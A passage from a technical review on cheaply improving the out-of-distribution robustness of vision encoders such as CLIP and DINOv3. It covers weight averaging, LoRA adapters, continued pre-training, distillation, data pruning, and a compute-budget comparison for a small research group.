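Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models gives a model that is more accurate than either, on both ImageNet and shifted images. This is surprising, since averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives one that does no better than chance. Fine-tuning apparently keeps the weights close enough to their starting point that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The original model is also more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the averaged model's predictions tend to follow whichever is more reliable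 on that kind of image.

WiSE-FT also makes the choice of settings less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but their accuracies under shift differed by up to eight points. A developer without data from the new domain could not have detected this difference. On the WILDS camera traps and satellite images, WiSE-FT beat plain fine-tuning by 6.2 and 3.5 points, although the original CLIP scored below 30% on both.

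The model must be able to classify before fine-tuning, which CLIP does through text. DINOv3 and other image-only encoders have no such classifier. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) avoids this problem by averaging a linear probe with the LP-FT model that starts from it.

Methods for fine-tuning CLIP have improved only modestly since 2021. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 65.2% under distribution shift for plain fine-tuning, and 86.1% and 75.8% for WiSE-FT. Newer methods reach at most 86.5% and 76.2%.

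Morelli and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changes the features, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a feature vector as a short list of entries from a large dictionary of concepts. Plain fine-tuning preserved only 19% of the original entries, WiSE-FT preserved 43%, and a simple penalty on any change in the features preserved 67%. They attribute most of the recoverable robustness to such penalties.

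These remedies may not help every model. *LARGO* (2025) tested PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, after training small add-on modules on one question set. Average accuracy on other question sets was 40.8% without either remedy, 40.4% with probing first and 40.2% with weight averaging. The add-on modules may already have kept the model close enough to the original that the remedies had little to fix.

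### Small adapters

Those add-on modules are adapters. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + s·BA

If W₀ is 384 by 384, it has 147,456 weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 6,144, about 4% as many. The scale s is fixed. Adapters save memory because the optimiser stores extra numbers only for the weights it trains. They save less arithmetic, since every image still needs a forward pass and most of a backward pass, so the factor of 3 in the cost formula falls to about 2.

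Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a medium-sized CLIP model on 100 images from each ImageNet class. Full fine-tuning reached 75.0% on ImageNet and averaged 42.5% on four shifted versions, while LoRA reached 76.6% and 55.9%. All eight adapter-style methods they tested, including one that trained only the network's bias terms, scored between 54.7% and 56.9% under shift, so the choice between them mattered little. But when they averaged the weights from before and after training, full fine-tuning overtook the adapters on both ImageNet and the shifted tests. A developer with enough memory for full fine-tuning may therefore not need adapters.

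Adapters can make a large encoder usable when there is too little GPU memory to fine-tune it fully. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) adapted a large CLIP model on one RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, where full fine-tuning was not feasible. Its method beat the best competing adapter by 1.5 points on real images and 5.2 on sketches.

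#### Fine-tuning DINOv3

Fine-tuning DINO models also brought little benefit in two recent studies. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) fine-tuned a large version of DINOv3 on 720,000 real and generated images. Over ten epochs, accuracy on unfamiliar image generators stayed between 74.5% and 75.1%, compared with 75.0% for the frozen encoder. For finding polyps in medical images, *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) found no significant gain in domain generalisation from fine-tuning DINO features.

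Full fine-tuning can fail when there are few labels. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained models to find the altered parts of images, using 5,123 training images. Two fully fine-tuned DINOv3 models averaged F1 scores of only 0.221 and 0.110 over five test sets, while a version with LoRA reached 0.350.

The most informative comparison uses radar data. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift*, Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) used spectrograms, images that show how the speed of a body's parts changes over time, to classify human activities such as walking and sitting down. DINOv3's training data probably contains few such images, so domain contamination is a smaller worry here. They adapted a small DINOv3 to one group of recordings, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on ten labelled examples per class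 from a new setting.

| Method | Same dataset, new people (%) | Older people (%) | New direction of movement (%) | New dataset and radar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.0 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 30.9 |
| Frozen encoder | 86.4 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 |
| Adapters | 92.8 | 77.5 | 83.6 | 66.9 |

Full fine-tuning was best on the mildest shift and collapsed on the most severe one. The frozen encoder did poorly when people moved across the radar's line of sight, because that changes the spectrograms in a way it couldn't have learned from photographs. Adapters were never far behind the best method. Replacing a supervised ImageNet encoder with DINOv3 added 8.5 points on the new dataset, while a better adapter design added only 1.1.

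This is not domain generalisation, because it relies on ten labelled examples per class. Without them, no method beat always guessing the most common activity on the new dataset, which would score 29.4%. By using a public encoder, the group avoided nearly all the computation and ran the whole study on one laptop GPU, but they still needed local labels.

### Continuing pre-training on the domain of interest

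A group with many unlabelled images can start from public weights and continue self-supervised training on its own images before any labelled training. This takes less compute than full pre-training because the dataset is smaller. A hundred epochs on 100,000 images with two views each would take a medium-sized vision transformer about 10¹⁸ multiply-adds, less than a supervised ResNet-50 run on ImageNet. Using adapters also reduces the memory needed. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes ExPLoRA, which adds LoRA modules to a vision transformer to adapt it to domains such as satellite imagery.

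The evidence on out-of-distribution accuracy is mixed. REMEDIS continued training a photograph-trained network on medical images. In new clinical settings, this improved accuracy only a little on most tasks but a lot on tissue slides. Continued training of a language model didn't help on the WILDS 2.0 text tasks.

The pathology company Waiv took a related approach, fine-tuning public encoders without labels so that their features don't depend on scanner and stain. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* tested the fine-tuned encoders on slides from five hospitals that were not in the fine-tuning data. Phikon-v2's features clustered by hospital before fine-tuning and by whether the tissue contained a tumour afterwards, and its robustness index rose from 0.47 to 0.81. However, the paper notes that the index doesn't measure accuracy under shift on a particular diagnostic task.

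The improvement on ordinary tasks was small. Averaged over the ten models, the score on a collection of slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the correlation between predicted and measured gene expression rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

The same paper concludes that correcting only the encoder's output, which takes less compute than retraining, can remove only part of the shift caused by a new scanner. The change seemed to move all the features by a nearly constant amount, which a developer could subtract. But when the researchers searched for the same tissue across scanners, the retrained encoder matched the original about eight layers earlier and finished with a mean average precision of 0.99, against 0.91 for the original.

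How much the pre-training images should resemble the target is still disputed. *A survey on design choices for self-supervised learning in computer vision* (Wittscher, 2026) reviewed 355 articles and found advantages in pre-training on the same domain as the later task. *FROST* (2026) reports a counterexample. Its method uses a frozen encoder to mark out objects in satellite images from a single example. The general DINOv3 encoder beat the version that Meta trained on satellite images by 14.3 points of intersection over union, a measure of how well the predicted and true regions overlap. Meta trained the satellite version separately, so the result is a reason for caution about narrow data, but it doesn't test the effect of continuing to train a general model.

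### Making pre-training itself cheaper

Some groups have data so unusual that no public encoder is a good start. They can still cut the cost of pre-training.

Memory is often the first obstacle for contrastive methods, and MoCo's queue avoids it. A queue of 65,536 feature vectors with 128 numbers each takes about 34 MB, half the memory that the activations of a single view take in SimCLR's ResNet-50. But on Office-Home, adding MoCo's loss lowered accuracy, as adding SimCLR's did.

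Gradient caching keeps the loss of a large batch and avoids its memory cost:

1. Run the batch through the encoder in small pieces, keeping only the features.
2. Compute the contrastive loss on all the features together, and store its gradient for each feature vector.
3. Run each piece through the encoder again, this time with activations, and continue the backward pass from the stored gradients.

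The extra forward pass raises the factor of 3 in the cost formula to 4, so training takes about a third more arithmetic. If the second pass repeats the same crops and other random choices, the gradient exactly matches the large batch's, and OOD accuracy should be the same. Batch normalisation breaks this match because it makes each image's features depend on the other images in its piece of the batch.

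Masked modelling reduces computation as well as memory use. A masked autoencoder passes only the visible quarter of the patches through its encoder, and needs one view of each image instead of two. Reconstructing the missing pixels adds some computation, and these methods often train for more epochs, which offsets part of the reduction. The features are not obviously more robust, since a masked autoencoder did slightly worse than DINO on ImageNet-R.

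Faster data loading speeds up training only when the processors are waiting for images, as they may have been for the smallest MoCo v3 transformer. Storing images already resized, or decoding them on the GPU, shortens the wait without changing the training computation. These changes shouldn't affect robustness unless the stored copies differ from the originals, for example because heavier compression removed texture.

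Shorter schedules save in proportion. Halving MoCo v3's schedule cost it less than a point on ImageNet, but that figure doesn't cover shifted data.

#### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the features of a large one, the teacher. It needs no labels, and the teacher needs only forward passes. Meta distilled the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 into smaller vision transformers. It also distilled it into four sizes of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that takes less compute to run, as *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) describes. The small DINOv3 in the radar study is also a distilled model.

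In pathology, a distilled model can be as robust as its teacher. H0-mini, distilled from the much larger H-Optimus-0, has a robustness index of 0.814, compared with 0.811 for its teacher. It did better than its teacher on the slide-level tasks (56.7 against 54.4) and worse at predicting gene expression (0.396 against 0.415). On PACS, by contrast, the smallest DINOv3 is almost four points behind the large one. Distillation mainly saves computation when the model is used, because someone still has to train the teacher. The student can also inherit the teacher's blind spots.

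### Training on fewer images

Web collections contain many copies and near-copies of the same picture, and training on each one takes compute. A developer can compute features with an existing encoder, group similar images, and keep one from each set of near-duplicates. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a deduplicated LAION-400M that was half the original size. A CLIP model trained on this half plus ImageNet was about eight points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch than the small original CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images from a different collection. The comparison is rough, but halving the collection clearly didn't destroy robustness to sketches.

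Whether pruning removes rare domains depends on the rule used. Removing near-duplicates mostly thins out subjects that appear many times, so it could raise the share of rare styles. But it could also remove most of a rare domain if the encoder used to compare images represents that domain poorly. For example, an encoder trained on few tissue slides may give thousands of different slides almost the same features, and pruning would then delete most of them as duplicates.

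Selecting images for their similarity to a reference set is riskier, because it favours whatever the reference set contains, which may be why DINOv2 did worse than OpenCLIP on renditions. Even small deletions can matter. Removing the images closest to the test sketches, only about 4% of the deduplicated LAION, lowered CLIP's score on sketches by about five points. A developer can check whether pruning has shrunk a domain's share of the data by running a domain classifier before and after, which takes one forward pass per image.

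### A worked comparison for a small group

Suppose a group has 100,000 images from several sites and four Nvidia V100s for one week, or 672 GPU-hours. The table compares the options with that budget. Estimates marked with an asterisk assume the speed of the SwAV run on ImageNet, about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ multiply-adds per GPU-hour.

| Option | V100-hours per run | Runs in the budget | Measured effect on shifted data |
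|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV from scratch on ImageNet, 100 epochs | 400 | 1 | Little or no effective robustness |
| SwAV on the group's own domain, as in WILDS 2.0 | 288 | 2 | +9.4 points on tumours, −3.2 on camera traps |
| Continued pre-training of a medium-sized public transformer, 100 epochs | about 110* | 6 | Small gains on most medical tasks, large on tissue slides |
| Fine-tuning a public encoder, probe first | under 24 | at least 28 | +9.6 points over plain fine-tuning, ten shifts |
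| Linear classifier on a large frozen encoder | under 1* | hundreds | 95.4% on PACS |

The fine-tuning figure comes from WILDS 2.0, where most methods took less than a day on one GPU. A large transformer would take longer and may need adapters to fit in memory. The continued pre-training estimate includes forward passes through a second, slowly changing encoder.

The group could test several frozen encoders in the first day, then spend up to 480 hours on 20 fine-tuning settings, the number that DomainBed uses, with one run each. Averaging the weights of each run with its starting point would require no further training. One continued pre-training run would bring the total to about 590 hours and leave time for three fine-tuning runs from the new encoder. Three runs are too few to detect a small gain if results vary as much as they did on the WILDS tumour patches. The standard deviation of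 ERM there was 7.4 points, so the difference between two averages of three such runs would have a standard error of about six points.
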